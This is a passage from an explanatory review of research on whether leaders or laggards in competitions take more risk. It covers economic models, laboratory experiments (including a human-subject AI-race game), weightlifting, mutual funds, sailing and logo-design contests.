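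With two funds, the one ahead at the interim date takes no risk, however small its lead, and the other takes maximum risk. With three or more, all the trailing funds take maximum risk, and so does the leader, unless its lead is large enough that it locks it in by taking no risk.

Suppose a leader faces two rivals, tied with each other, in the last round of a research race. Each of the three can choose a standard deviation of up to 15 points in its result, and both rivals choose 15. If the leader is 5 points ahead, it wins 40% of the time by playing safe and 43% by gambling as well. If it is 15 points ahead, it wins 71% of the time by playing safe and 63% by gambling. Playing safe becomes the better choice at a lead of about 8 points, or about 22 points if there are ten tied rivals.

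As a rough rule for these cases, a leader should play safe if that gives it about an even chance of winning or better. Playing safe always gives it those odds against a single rival, but may not against many.

Only the fund that is ahead at the interim date can lock in its lead, so all the funds take maximum risk at the start to win that chance. In this model the laggards never raise their risk to catch up, because they are already taking as much as they can. Only the leader ever cuts its risk, and only if its lead is large enough. The leader can still end up taking less risk than the laggards, as in the two-firm theory. To tell the two accounts apart, a researcher has to know how much risk each competitor took before the ranking emerged, and how large the lead was.

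A leader can take more risk than a laggard if both can take the same gamble. Chen and colleagues cite a 2003 model by Taylor in which two funds choose between a risky and a riskless option, and the fund that is ahead takes more of the risk common to both. Similarly, in Cabral's matching pennies, the leader protects its lead by copying its rival, even when the rival gambles.

### When the prizes change

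In Whitmeyer's model, more unequal prizes raise both the average and the riskiness of output, because a larger top prize makes an exceptional result more worthwhile and a middling one less so. Suppose three identical competitors compete for a fixed budget of prize money, and the cost of a result rises with its square root, so that each further improvement costs less than the one before. Giving the whole budget to the winner, instead of two-thirds to first place and one-third to second, raises average performance by 35% and doubles its standard deviation.

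In Whitmeyer's model, the competitors are identical and choose only once, so no firm is ahead or behind. The result concerns how much risk a contest produces in total. Finding out whether firms that are behind gamble requires comparing firms within the same race, where all face the same rewards.

Whitmeyer also applies the model to a patent race in which firms pay for a better chance of an early breakthrough. The firms spend more on speed, and succeed earlier, than would be best for them as a group. If one firm succeeds a month before its rival would have, it collects the whole prize, but the group only gets the prize a month sooner. Rushing in an industry is therefore not evidence that any firm is trying to catch up.

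Whether competition makes research as a whole too risky is a separate question from which firm in a race takes the risk. Economists disagreed about it in the 1980s, and De Meza and Klette wrote partly to contradict earlier work by Dasgupta and Stiglitz. Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market R&D Portfolios*, later gave the exact condition under which a market is biased against risky projects.

Prizes for second place can also keep a laggard from quitting. In an extension of Liu's model, the organiser of a contest divides a fixed budget between winner and loser, and the laggard has some chance of finishing first. If the budget is large enough, almost equal prizes keep both firms from ever quitting, which brings success sooner. A winner-take-all prize is best only if the budget is too small for that. Kim and colleagues find instead that giving everything to the winner draws out the most effort,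 but their competitors start level and choose only once, so none can fall behind and become discouraged.

### Other reasons for leaders to be cautious

Leaders may avoid radical projects for reasons unrelated to variance. The best known is the replacement effect, which Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A firm that already earns profits from a product will lose some of them if it brings out a better one, while a newcomer has no existing profits to lose.

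Suppose an established firm earns 60 a year, and a new product would earn 100 but make the old one obsolete. The new product would add 40 a year to the established firm's earnings and 100 to a newcomer's. If developing it costs the equivalent of 50 a year, only the newcomer will do it. An improvement to the old product that adds 10 a year doesn't replace any existing earnings, so the established firm gains the full 10. An outsider would see a market leader making small improvements while a newcomer attempts something radical, which is also what the variance account predicts.

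The two accounts differ when the breakthrough is certain. A leader worried only about a wide spread of results would take a radical project that is sure to work, while a firm protecting its existing profits would still hesitate. They also differ for a firm that leads in technology but has few sales. It has little to replace, so only the variance account predicts caution. A laggard with large sales of an older product should be cautious according to the replacement effect but gamble according to the variance account.

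Firm size is another possible explanation. *Research and Development with Asymmetric Firm Sizes* (Rosen, 1991) offers a model of why large firms spend more on research than small ones while small firms make a disproportionate share of major innovations. In the model, the larger firm invests more but chooses safer projects, so it makes fewer major innovations.

Large firms may also prefer small improvements because they can spread the cost over more sales. A change that saves 1 dollar a unit and costs 1 million dollars to develop is profitable for a firm that sells 10 million units, but not for one that sells half a million. In *Big firms have different incentives*, Clancy considers whether incentives like this one explain the finding that larger firms produce fewer innovations per dollar of research, and more incremental ones.

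Market leaders are usually large and their challengers small, so comparing them can't separate Rosen's account from the variance account. A better test is to look at large firms that have fallen behind and small firms that have moved ahead. If size determines how much risk a firm takes, the large firm will keep choosing safe projects after it loses the lead, and the small one will keep taking risks after it gains it. If position does, both will switch strategies soon after they trade places, before either has grown or shrunk much.

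| Condition | Leader's choice | Laggard's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms, one fixed prize, one round | Safe | Risky |
| Laggard can quit; risky project no better on average | Safe | Risky until the gap reaches a threshold, then quits |
| Laggard can quit; risky project somewhat better on average | Safe, then risky when the laggard is close to quitting | Risky, then quits |
| Laggard can quit; risky project much better on average | Risky | Risky, then quits |
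| Laggard can quit and has no way to overtake in expected progress | Carries on alone | Quits at once |
| Effort is a choice; very small gap | Risky | Risky |
| Effort is a choice; very large gap | Safe | Safe |
| Three or more firms; small lead | Risky | Risky |
| Three or more firms; large lead | Safe | Risky |
| Replacement effect | Avoids projects that would displace its own profits | Avoids them only if it has such profits |
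| Firm size decides | Safe if it is the larger firm | Safe if it is the larger firm |

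## Laboratory experiments on who takes risks

The simplest case in the theory, two competitors and one prize, is the easiest to test in a laboratory because an experimenter can set the gap between them, the projects and the reward. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, studied a contest in which two players chose at the same time between a safe and a risky strategy. They varied the size of one player's lead and the correlation between the results of the two risky strategies.

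As in Cabral's race, a leader can protect itself by taking a gamble that tends to succeed or fail along with its rival's. Suppose the leader is 5 points ahead and the laggard takes a gamble with a standard deviation of 15. The leader stays ahead 63% of the time if it plays safe. If it takes a gamble of the same size, it stays ahead 59% of the time when the two results are independent, but 70% of the time when their correlation is 0.8. Playing safe and gambling are equally good for the leader when the correlation is 0.5. An observer who doesn't know the correlation therefore can't tell whether a leader's gamble is a cautious move. Nieken and Sliwka report that their participants mostly behaved as the model predicted.

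### A gamble that is worse on average

Under the theory, a laggard should accept a lower average result in return for a wider spread of results. Lee (2012), in *Rational Long Shot in Dynamic Tournaments with Interim Performance Feedback*, tested this with 108 students at National Taiwan University. The students competed in pairs for 24 rounds. In each round they chose a scoring scheme, then played three games of matching pennies against each other. The safe scheme gave one point per win. The long shot gave nine points for winning all three games and nothing otherwise. The student with more points at the end won 400 New Taiwan dollars, about US$13.50, and the other won nothing.

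A player with even odds earns 1.5 points a round on average from the safe scheme. The long shot pays nine points one time in eight, for a lower average of 1.125 (Lee gives 1.25) and a standard deviation more than three times as large. The safe scheme pays at most three points, so a player four points behind in the last round can't catch up by choosing it, but has a 12.5% chance of winning with the long shot.

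Lee worked out the best choice for every score and round and compared it with what 96 of the students did, leaving out 12 whose answers in a separate test of risk attitudes were inconsistent. The students made the best choice about 78% of the time. In the last eight rounds, being behind raised the probability of choosing the long shot by 56 percentage points. Past long shots did not significantly predict being behind later, so being behind seems to have led to the gambling, rather than the reverse.

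The students were slow to gamble, though. Laggards who should have chosen the long shot did so 38% of the time in the first eight rounds, 43% in the next eight and 69% in the last eight. When the safe scheme was the better choice, students picked it at least 86% of the time throughout.

Two other results fit the theory less well. In a few positions a leader should gamble too, because a nine-point gain would put the lead out of reach, but students in those positions played safe 95% of the time. Laggards who could no longer win also chose the long shot about as often as those who still had a chance. Lee suggests that players also cared about the final margin, which would account for both results. If so, some of the laggards' gambling came from a dislike of losing badly, which a firm may not share.

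### People who should gamble and don't

Contestants were also reluctant to gamble in *Hold or roll* (Seale, Stein and Rapoport, 2014), which reports three experiments on races in which contestants take turns. On each turn, a contestant could keep her gains and pass the move to her rival, or try for more and risk a temporary setback. The dice game Pig works this way. A player adds up her rolls until she stops, but loses the turn's points if she rolls a one.

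In the dice game Pig, a player who wants the most points per turn should stop rolling at about 20. But a player who is 40 points short of winning should keep rolling well past 20 if the rival needs only one more point, because the rival will get that point on the next turn five times out of six.

Seale and colleagues calculated the equilibrium and found that people chose the riskless option too often. The bias was much smaller when contestants had to commit in advance to how long they would keep taking the risk. Committing early may have helped because someone who decides roll by roll has to risk her gains again each time. A company that reviews a long project every few months puts its managers in a similar position.

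*The Risk of Caution* (Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2020) found a stronger bias among people training for the job. The 191 participants were master's students in business and finance at the University of California, San Diego, typically with five years of work experience. Each played the head of a company's research group and chose among invented projects that seven reviewers had scored from 1 to 5.

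A project's result was a random draw whose mean and variance matched those of its reviewers' scores. The instructions explained that a project that split the reviewers could therefore turn out very well or very badly. Students whose projects finished in the top quarter won $25, and those in the top tenth won $100. Nobody lost anything by finishing last. With so few winners, the riskier of two projects with the same average score was the better choice.

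In the first experiment, the students ranked four projects in each of ten sets. When two projects had the same average score, the students preferred the one with the lower variance 75% of the time. Carson and colleagues give the example of one project that all seven reviewers score 4 and another that gets three 3s, one 4 and three 5s. The students would be 16 percentage points less likely to choose the second, although it is the only one with any top scores.

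The second experiment displayed each project's variance next to its average, to make the difference easier to see. The students became more cautious, and most were now willing to accept a lower average to avoid a high variance. In the third, they assembled eight portfolios from projects costing between $1 million and $10 million, and were most cautious when their budgets were smallest. A laggard with little money might be cautious too.

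Students who were more tolerant of risk in a separate set of questions chose riskier projects and scored better. Carson and colleagues conclude that firms wanting breakthroughs should consider the risk attitudes of the people who choose projects. They also argue that no degree of risk aversion can explain the students' choices, since a wider spread of possible scores only improved their chance of a prize. That holds for students whose expected score was below the winning threshold, but a student who believed she was well above it would have had a reason to play safe, and the students didn't learn their standing until they had finished.

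This experiment therefore can't show whether laggards gamble more than leaders, but it shows that rewarding variance may not be enough to make people choose it, even when they have studied risk.

### Learning one's rank

*More effort or better technologies?* (Clochard, Hollard and Wirtz, 2019) reports a field experiment on what happens when competitors do learn their standing. In 2011, 14-year-old girls in two Iranian schools took four maths tests, a week apart, without knowing they were part of an experiment. The two best pupils in each class of about 30 won a prize worth roughly €50. In one school, 91 pupils saw only their own marks. In the other, 83 pupils also learned their class rank, privately.

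Clochard and colleagues use "technology" to mean a way of studying, such as working with friends or revising late at night. In their model, a pupil can try a new method without knowing whether it will help. She can't judge from her mark alone whether it did, because the test may have been easy, but she can judge from her rank. She stops experimenting if she is comfortably on course for the prize and tries something else if she is behind. A new method that is as likely to hurt as to help is the kind of gamble that Cabral's laggards take.

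Between the first and last tests, scores rose by about 8 points out of 160 in the school without ranks, and by about 10 points more than that in the school with ranks. Pupils who could no longer win a prize even with a perfect final test still improved, so a last gamble for the prize can't explain their progress. They may have been finding better methods, which pupils at any rank have good reason to adopt.

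Clochard and colleagues did not observe how the pupils studied, so they inferred the change of method from the marks. Each treatment covered only one school, so any other difference between the two schools during those weeks, such as a better teacher at one of them, would look like an effect of feedback.

### A race with a dangerous short cut

Laboratory experiments on research races have often measured spending. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, for example, Kassab and Xie (2025) paired players in a patent race, varied their starting positions and recorded how much they invested, but not how much risk they took.

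In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had players choose between two kinds of development. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the rest ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The instructions described two companies competing for "technological supremacy" and did not mention AI.

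In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe move advanced the player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately. If only one player chose unsafe development, that player earned 2.4 units and the safe player earned 0.6. If both made the same choice, each earned 2 units for unsafe development or 1 for safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

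Players who won or tied a race risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in it. The risk equalled the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment. With a maximum of 60%, a player who made unsafe moves in half the rounds had a 30% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither held. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose unsafe moves 56% of the time in both treatments. They also expected participants' attitudes to risk to predict unsafe play, but these attitudes, measured by a separate choice among six gambles, did not.

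The researchers added the 10% treatment later, after their first results differed from their model's predictions. Participants in it chose unsafe moves 64% of the time. The difference from the other two treatments was barely statistically significant in a simple comparison, and not significant in regressions that controlled for other factors. The 10% treatment also had a higher share of South African participants, 69% compared with 23% in the 60% treatment.

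### How much being behind mattered

The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, meaning Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it after seeing the data. They used regressions to predict each move from the previous round's moves and the gap. In one regression, each extra step of lead lowered the log-odds of an unsafe move by 0.296 (p = 0.048). In another, which left out the player's first move of the race, each step lowered them by 0.238 (p = 0.113), which is not statistically significant.

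A coefficient of −0.296 would lower a 58% chance of an unsafe move, the average in the experiment, to about 51%. But it applies only when both players made a safe move in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients gives the effect of one extra step of lead in the other cases:

| Previous round | Effect on log-odds, first move left out | Effect on log-odds, first move included |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.238 | −0.296 |
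| Player safe, rival unsafe | −0.037 | −0.078 |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +0.210 | +0.170 |
| Both unsafe | +0.249 | +0.205 |

After playing unsafe, players with a bigger lead were slightly more likely to do so again. Since people chose unsafe moves more than half the time, both players played safe in only a minority of rounds. In a simpler regression with a single effect for all cases, leaders were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe (+0.106, p < 0.1).

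Part of the difficulty is how players get ahead. Everyone moves at least one step a round, so a player's lead is exactly half the difference between the two players' numbers of unsafe moves, and the leader is always the one who has made more of them. People with a taste for unsafe moves will tend to lead and to keep making them, which could hide any caution that comes from being ahead. Including the first move partly accounts for this taste, which may be why doing so strengthens the result. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of taste from the effect of position, because it didn't assign players to be ahead or behind.

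The rival's last move was a better predictor. When both players had been safe and the rival switched to unsafe, the log-odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 0.6 (p = 0.002), enough to raise a 58% chance to 72%. That held with and without the first move. The effect was weaker in the statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, which allowed some pairs to be riskier than others throughout. In that model its coefficient was 0.28 (p = 0.057), and the coefficient for the gap was −0.29 (p = 0.064). Some of the apparent reply to the rival may be a general difference between pairs.

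Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as causal, because each move depends on the whole history of the race. There is therefore moderate evidence that people match a rival's unsafe play, and weak evidence that falling behind makes them play unsafely.

### Speed bought with risk

Even a clear result would not have tested the theory of variance, because an unsafe move always advances the player by 1.5 steps. Like skipping safety tests, it adds speed but no variance. A laggard catches up only if it plays unsafe while the leader plays safe. If both play unsafe, the gap stays the same. An experiment could test the effect of variance by having the risky move advance a player by either 0 or 2 steps with equal odds, which has the same average as a safe move.

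The setback also differs from a failed research project because it comes after the race is over and doesn't change who won. It resembles an accident that harms only the firm responsible.

The rules do give a player who is behind less to lose. A player who is certain to finish second faces no setback and gains 1.4 units from each unsafe move, whatever the rival does. A player who is certain to win a nine-round race gains at most the same 1.4 units, but puts about 110 units at greater risk. If the maximum risk of a setback is 60%, one more unsafe move raises the risk by 6.7 percentage points, for an expected loss of about 7 units. If the maximum is 10%, the expected loss is about 1.2 units, so a secure leader has little reason to stop making unsafe moves.

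The rules can reward falling behind. If both players make unsafe moves throughout a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, they tie, and each can expect 6.8 units after allowing for the setback. If one of them instead makes a safe move in the first round and unsafe moves after that, that player finishes half a step behind, faces no risk, and earns 16.6 units. Fernández Domingos and Han note that deliberately staying behind is then safer than winning. Real firms seldom have this incentive, so the choices of players who were behind in this treatment are a poor guide to how lagging firms behave.

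### From individuals to firms

Laboratory experiments record every choice, which studies of firms usually cannot do, and they can separate the effect of being ahead or behind from differences in skill or money. Lee's experiment comes closest to separating them because matching pennies is almost pure luck. Only 2 of the 96 students won significantly more or less than half their games, so the ones who fell behind were not weaker players. Her result is the best laboratory evidence here that being behind itself makes people gamble.

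It is less certain how far these results apply to firms. The prizes were small, from £2 in the online race to $100 in the project experiments, and the longest contest ran for a few weeks. Players could see the exact gap and usually knew the odds, whereas a company has to estimate how far ahead its rival is and how likely an untried project is to work. Players also didn't have to raise money to stay in the race and couldn't leave it for an easier one.

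Companies also decide through committees and budgets, which might correct one person's excessive caution or add to it. Students who lost in the experiments earned the same whether they had gambled or played safe, but a manager whose gamble fails may lose a job they would have kept by finishing a respectable second.

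## Evidence from sport and fund management

Professional athletes and fund managers compete for prizes that can make a career, so small stakes can't explain their choices. They also know how they are doing against their rivals, because a weightlifter can read the scoreboard and a fund manager can look up other funds' performance on any day. In some of these contests, researchers can observe how much risk a competitor chose separately from how the gamble turned out. That is hard with companies, because a firm whose research produced nothing may have gambled and lost, or may have done a safe project badly.

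### What weightlifters announce

A weightlifter gets three attempts at each of two lifts, the snatch and the clean and jerk, and the score is the sum of the heaviest successful attempt at each. Athletes announce each weight before they try it, and announcing a heavier one means accepting a greater chance of failure for a possible higher score. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, collected the announcements and results of 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006.

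First attempts at the snatch average 122 kg and succeed 73% of the time, while third attempts average 128 kg and succeed 40% of the time. For a given athlete, each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points.

Genakos and Pagliero could compare the weights the same athlete announced at different ranks on the same day, because an athlete's rank typically moves by about six places during a competition as attempts succeed and fail. Comparing different athletes would reveal little, since the best ones both rank higher and lift more.

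| Rank before the attempt | Extra weight announced, compared with being first |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.4 kg |
| 3rd | 0.5 kg |
| 4th | 0.7 kg |
| 6th | 0.9 kg |
| 8th | 0.8 kg |
| 10th | 0.8 kg |
| 13th | 0.6 kg |

Athletes ranked below 17th place showed no significant difference from the leader. A second method, which allows for the effect of luck in earlier attempts on both rank and the next announcement, produces the same pattern with a higher peak of at least 1.8 kg in sixth place. That is half the usual increase between attempts, but it lowers the chance of success by only about two percentage points, so athletes just behind the leaders gamble more, but only moderately.

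Risk therefore rises and then falls with rank, a pattern called an inverted U. The largest steps in value are between first and second place and between third and fourth. An athlete in first place can only lose from a reshuffle, while one in fourth would win a medal by moving up a place. Near the bottom, the gain from moving up a place is about equal to the loss from moving down one, so a wider spread of results brings no gain to offset the lower chance of success.

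The prediction that competitors take more risk the further behind they are holds here only for those who can still reach a prize. Comparing the leader with everyone behind would understate the effect, and comparing first place with last would miss it.

Rank is also a crude measure of the gap, since the athlete ranked just above may be 1 kg or 15 kg ahead. Compared with the usual case, in which the rivals in front and behind were both close, athletes announced weights 1.2 kg heavier when only the rival in front was close and 1.2 kg lighter when only the rival behind was close.

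Leading weightlifters also fail more often than the weights they announce would suggest. At the same weight, an athlete is at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed when sixth than when first, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to pressure. Anyone who judged risk by results alone might therefore conclude that leaders gamble.

### Racing, golf and football

*Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament* (Bothner, Kang and Stuart, 2007) examines risk-taking in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Among other influences, it considers "crowding from below", the number of competitors able to overtake a given driver. In theory, crowding should push a leader towards risk, because a leader with more rivals needs a bigger lead before playing safe is the better choice. The weightlifters fit this theory, as they announced heavier weights when more than half the field was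 within 10 kg of them.

Golfers face a choice almost as visible as the weightlifter's. On a par-five hole, which a good player should finish in five strokes, they must often choose between a bold and a conservative second shot (McFall and Rotthoff, 2020, *Risk-taking dynamics in tournaments*). In match play, two golfers compete hole by hole, so the one behind knows exactly how many holes they have to win back. *Should Sports Professionals Consider Their Adversary's Strategy?* uses data from the PGA Tour, the main American professional circuit, and estimates that players would gain modestly by adapting to their opponent.

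One possible reason is that golfers can't change the spread of their results much. In the one-round example, a laggard 10 points behind has a 2.3% chance of overtaking with a standard deviation of 5. If its boldest option raised the standard deviation only to 5.5, with the same average, its chance would be 3.5%.

*Leading Effect, Risk Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* examines professional football teams that meet in two successive matches, where circumstances outside the teams' control gave one side the better start. This natural experiment makes the study better placed than most to separate cause from effect. It found no support for the prediction that teams with nothing to lose take more risk in the second match, or for the ideas that leaders try harder or sabotage their rivals. The gap after one match may usually be small enough to close with ordinary play, or football may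 offer few gambles worth taking. Either explanation would be consistent with the theory, but the result is still a reason not to assume that everyone who is behind gambles.

### Fund managers at mid-year

A mutual fund invests money for many people, and the company that runs it usually earns a fixed percentage of what the fund holds. Chen and colleagues find that the top 5% of funds in a year grow by nearly 12% from new money alone the next year, and that inflows rise most steeply within the top fifth. A poor year drives away less money than a good year attracts, so a manager who is behind in June has a reason to gamble before the December ranking.

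Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested whether funds that are behind take more risk, using 334 growth-oriented American funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year raised the volatility of their returns later in the year more than funds that were ahead. The effect grew as the industry expanded and investors became more attentive to performance, as one would expect if rewards caused it.

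A fund's returns may become more volatile, however, without any decision by its manager. Chevalier and Ellison (1995) came closer to measuring managers' intentions in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*. They used data from 1982 to 1992 to estimate how much new money each level of performance attracted, and worked out which funds stood to gain from taking more risk and which from taking less. They then compared the shares that funds held in September with those they held in December, and found that managers had changed the risk of their portfolios in the direction that stood to attract more money.

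Later researchers disputed the mid-year result. In *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Busse (2001) repeated the comparison with daily returns and found no difference between losers and winners. He traced the earlier difference to a bias in the monthly estimates that arises because a fund's returns on successive days are not independent. The monthly estimates are also much noisier. A standard deviation estimated from six monthly returns has a typical error of about 32%, compared with about 6% for half a year of daily returns.

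Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found another problem, which he calls sorting bias. Ranking funds by return partly ranks them by risk. Suppose funds normally have a volatility of 15%, but in the first half of one year some happen to run at 18% and others at 12%. If share prices rise, the riskier funds fill the top of the table. When every fund goes back to 15%, the winners appear to have cut their risk and the losers to have raised it, although nobody reacted to the ranking. If prices fall, the riskier funds fill the bottom, and the losers appear to have cut their risk. After correcting for this bias, Schwarz still found that losers increased their risk, whether or not the market had been rising.

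Huang, Sialm and Zhang (2009) found in *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance* that funds that increased their risk later did worse than funds that kept it stable. Funds that expected to benefit most from a change of risk were more likely to increase it, and did particularly badly afterwards. This fits the theory that a laggard will accept worse average results in exchange for a wider spread. But unskilled managers making poor trades could produce the same pattern. Huang and colleagues attribute it to a conflict of interest between managers and their investors.

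### When both ends play safe

The largest of these studies gives the least support to the idea that laggards gamble. Chen and colleagues used daily returns for 58,419 fund-years between 1999 and 2022, and treated each year in each of 12 investment styles as a separate contest. Managers in the top fifth at the end of June cut their volatility in the second half of the year by 0.42 percentage points more than managers in the middle, and those in the bottom fifth cut theirs by 0.34 points more. Average volatility was 20%, so both differences were small.

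The size of the lead mattered more. Each extra percentage point of lead went with a further cut in volatility of 0.63 points. This implies that a leader at the 95th percentile, 3.4 points clear of the top-fifth boundary, cut its volatility by about 1.1 points more than the median leader, which was 1.5 points clear. Leaders also cut more as the year went on. Measured from December, their typical cut was 0.82 points, while the cut among laggards was no longer distinguishable from zero.

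Chen and colleagues conclude that the leading funds are the ones reacting to the ranking. Their theory holds that trailing funds are already taking all the risk they can, which doesn't explain why those funds cut back at all. Sorting bias may also affect their results. The funds at the top and bottom of the June table probably took the most risk in the first half, so a return to normal would look like caution at both ends, and more so the further a fund was from the middle. Chen and colleagues reply that distance from the middle mattered much more for leaders than for laggards, which chance alone would not explain. Only that difference, not the leaders' whole cut in risk, is good evidence that they were protecting a lead.

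Fear of dismissal could explain why some managers who are behind play safe. *Mutual fund tournaments*, a review by Boumda, Duxbury and colleagues, cites a 2009 study by Kempf and others, which found that managers who were behind took less risk than winners when their jobs were in danger, while pay mattered more when jobs were safe. A manager at risk of dismissal needs to avoid finishing at the bottom, which does not require catching up with the winners.

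The same review includes a 2011 study by Hu and others that found the opposite of the weightlifters' pattern, with managers who had done very well or very badly taking the most risk. Perhaps a manager far below the line for dismissal has little to lose, while one far above it can have a bad year and keep the job. Chen and colleagues, like Genakos and Pagliero, found the most risk-taking between the extremes. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. *Mutual Fund Risk* looks at managers' trades and finds no link between past performance and trades that move a fund away from its benchmark, and only weak evidence that managers who are behind trade to reduce risk.

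Some studies find that leaders take more risk. *Fund Family Tournament and Performance Consequences* found that, among British funds competing within the same company, managers ahead at mid-year raised their risk more than those behind. They then earned better returns after allowing for the risk, which Zhang, Ding and colleagues take as a sign of skill. If so, we don't need a theory of races to explain the result, because anyone would choose a riskier project that is also better on average.

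Basak and Makarov offer a different reason, based on a model in which funds cannot sell short (bet on a share price falling) and the winners at mid-year choose the more volatile portfolios. They argue that evidence of winners taking more risk therefore doesn't count against tournament incentives. But if a theory allows either side to gamble depending on the rules, a finding about who gambled can support it only if the researcher established the rules first.

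### Leaders who copy the boat behind

Sailors in two-boat races protect a lead as Cabral's leader does, by copying the rival. In a tactic called covering, the boat ahead changes course when the boat behind does, so that both meet the same wind.

Suppose the leader in a two-boat sailing race is 30 seconds ahead, and the wind is equally likely to favour the left or the right side of the course by 40 seconds. If the boats take opposite sides, the leader loses half the time. If the leader follows the laggard, it finishes 30 seconds ahead whatever the wind does. The laggard therefore wants to take the opposite side from the leader, even if that side looks slightly worse.

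Jan-Michael Ross and Dmitry Sharapov studied sailing races to see whether copying helps in practice. According to Working Capital Review, their 2015 paper, *When the Leader Follows*, hypothesises that a leader in a winner-take-all contest is more likely to stay ahead of a follower if it imitates the follower. An Imperial College London article presents imitation as an effective defence for leaders, with sailing as its example. The sailing evidence is the closest match to Cabral's model because a crew's choice of course is visible and separate from its effort. But a crew with a comfortable lead may find it easier to follow its rival, so a test has to compare boats with similar leads.

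Copying is harder with more rivals, as Cabral notes about races with many boats. In the example, if two laggards take opposite sides of the course, the leader loses half the time whichever one it follows. Singleton's *Researchers reveal how the America's Cup teaches businesses about rivalry* reports that Ross and Sharapov later studied this problem using fleet races from the America's Cup World Series of 2011 to 2013.

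Leading fund managers can also cover laggards, in a sense. If a laggard bets on the whole stock market rising, the leader can cancel the threat by making the same bet, so the laggard needs a bet specific to its own fund. Chen and colleagues removed the parts of each return that came from common sources, such as the market as a whole, and found that leaders still cut their risk. The leaders were therefore giving up fund-specific bets, not only reducing their exposure to the market.

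The business examples in the Imperial article fit less closely. Procter & Gamble launched its Swiffer mop after a similar product was on sale in Japan, and Meta added features to Facebook that resemble those of Snapchat and TikTok. Both companies copied products already on the market, whereas covering means choosing the same course before anyone knows whether it is a good one. Copying a success later also limits what a laggard can gain, but it doesn't make the two firms' research succeed or fail together, and it works only if the leader can catch up before customers leave. According to a second Imperial College London article, a company needs, for example, the right distribution network to respond quickly, and imitation may not suit a firm whose goal is absolute rather than relative performance.

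### From a season to a research race

A World Economic Forum (2017) article on the weightlifting research compares the athletes with a pharmaceutical firm that falls behind in a patent race and starts exploring riskier projects. It is much harder for the firm to judge where it stands, though. A weightlifter knows to the kilogram what it will take to win a medal, while a drug company may not know that it is behind, because it often sees its rival's patents and trial results long after the work was done. Even in match-play golf, where players know the score, the study of PGA Tour data cites the difficulty of getting precise statistics on an opponent as a reason to ignore the opponent's strategy.

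A fixed end also makes gambling more attractive to competitors who are behind. Weightlifters have six attempts, and funds compete for the December ranking. Leading managers become more cautious late in the year, which suggests that the deadline matters to them. The laggard in the earlier worked race would give up much more average progress for the risky project if the race were about to end than if it continued. Studies of contests with deadlines therefore probably overstate how much a lagging firm would sacrifice for a chance to catch up in a race without one.

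Athletes and fund managers can also change how much risk they take quickly. A weightlifter chooses a weight before every attempt, and a manager can add risk in a day by buying futures, contracts that track share prices without requiring the money to buy the shares. Research projects last for years, and a firm can't easily swap one for another when its position changes. A company that fell behind last year may still be running the cautious projects it chose when it was ahead.

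## Evidence from innovation contests and company research

Innovation contests run for days or weeks, and the organiser keeps every entry, so researchers can see which competitors tried something new and what they knew about their rivals at the time. Gross (2018), in *Creativity Under Fire*, studied online contests in which small businesses and non-profit organisations buy a logo from freelance designers. The 122 contests lasted about eight days and drew about 33 designers each, with a single prize that averaged $250.

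During a contest, the sponsor can rate any design from one to five stars. Designers see the ratings their rivals' designs have received, but not which design received which rating. Fewer than 4% of rated designs get five stars. One five-star design improves a designer's chance of winning as much as a dozen four-star designs would, so a designer who has one competes mainly with others who do too.

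### Logo designers under pressure

Gross measured originality with image-comparison software that scores the similarity of two logos from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (a perfect match). In his example, two logos that share a circular frame but little else score 0.31, and two that differ mainly in their lettering score 0.71. The safe project is a tweak, meaning a new entry that closely resembles the designer's own earlier work, and the risky project is an original design.

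Designers who had just received their first five-star rating usually entered a near copy of their own work next. For a $250 prize, Gross's estimates imply that the similarity score rose by about 0.65 compared with designers whose ratings were low, but by only about 0.22 if a rival already had five stars. A second or third top-rated rival made no further difference to originality. Competition had no measurable effect on designers with low ratings, who seldom reused their work.

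Sponsors log in at unpredictable times, so chance largely determined whether a designer knew about a rival's five-star rating when she started her next entry. Designers also didn't react to ratings that sponsors had not yet given. Both facts make it likely that the rivalry itself caused the change.

Some designers responded to rivals by quitting. Gross sorted top-rated designers' entries into tweaks, original designs and last entries before the designer quit. The share of original designs was highest, at 52%, when a designer faced exactly one top-rated rival. With three or more such rivals, nearly 70% of entries were the designer's last.

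He also estimated how these choices varied with a designer's chance of winning. His estimates imply the following probabilities:

| Chance of winning | Tweaks and continues | Enters original work and continues | Stops after this entry | Original share among those who continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57% | 39% | 4% | 41% |
| 60% | 43% | 47% | 10% | 53% |
| 40% | 27% | 48% | 24% | 64% |
| 20% | 14% | 40% | 46% | 74% |

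The last column fits the theory well, because the designers who stayed in the contest took more risk the worse their chances were. The method assumes a steady trend, so it could not have shown a reversal near the bottom, but Gross reports that more flexible versions gave similar patterns. Weightlifters far behind the leaders did not gamble in this way. Gross suggests that in weightlifting, choices about risk are hard to separate from choices about effort. The difference may also arise because designers who give up drop out of the comparison, while weightlifters with no hope of a medal may still take their remaining attempts at a comfortable weight.

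### A gamble that is also a good investment

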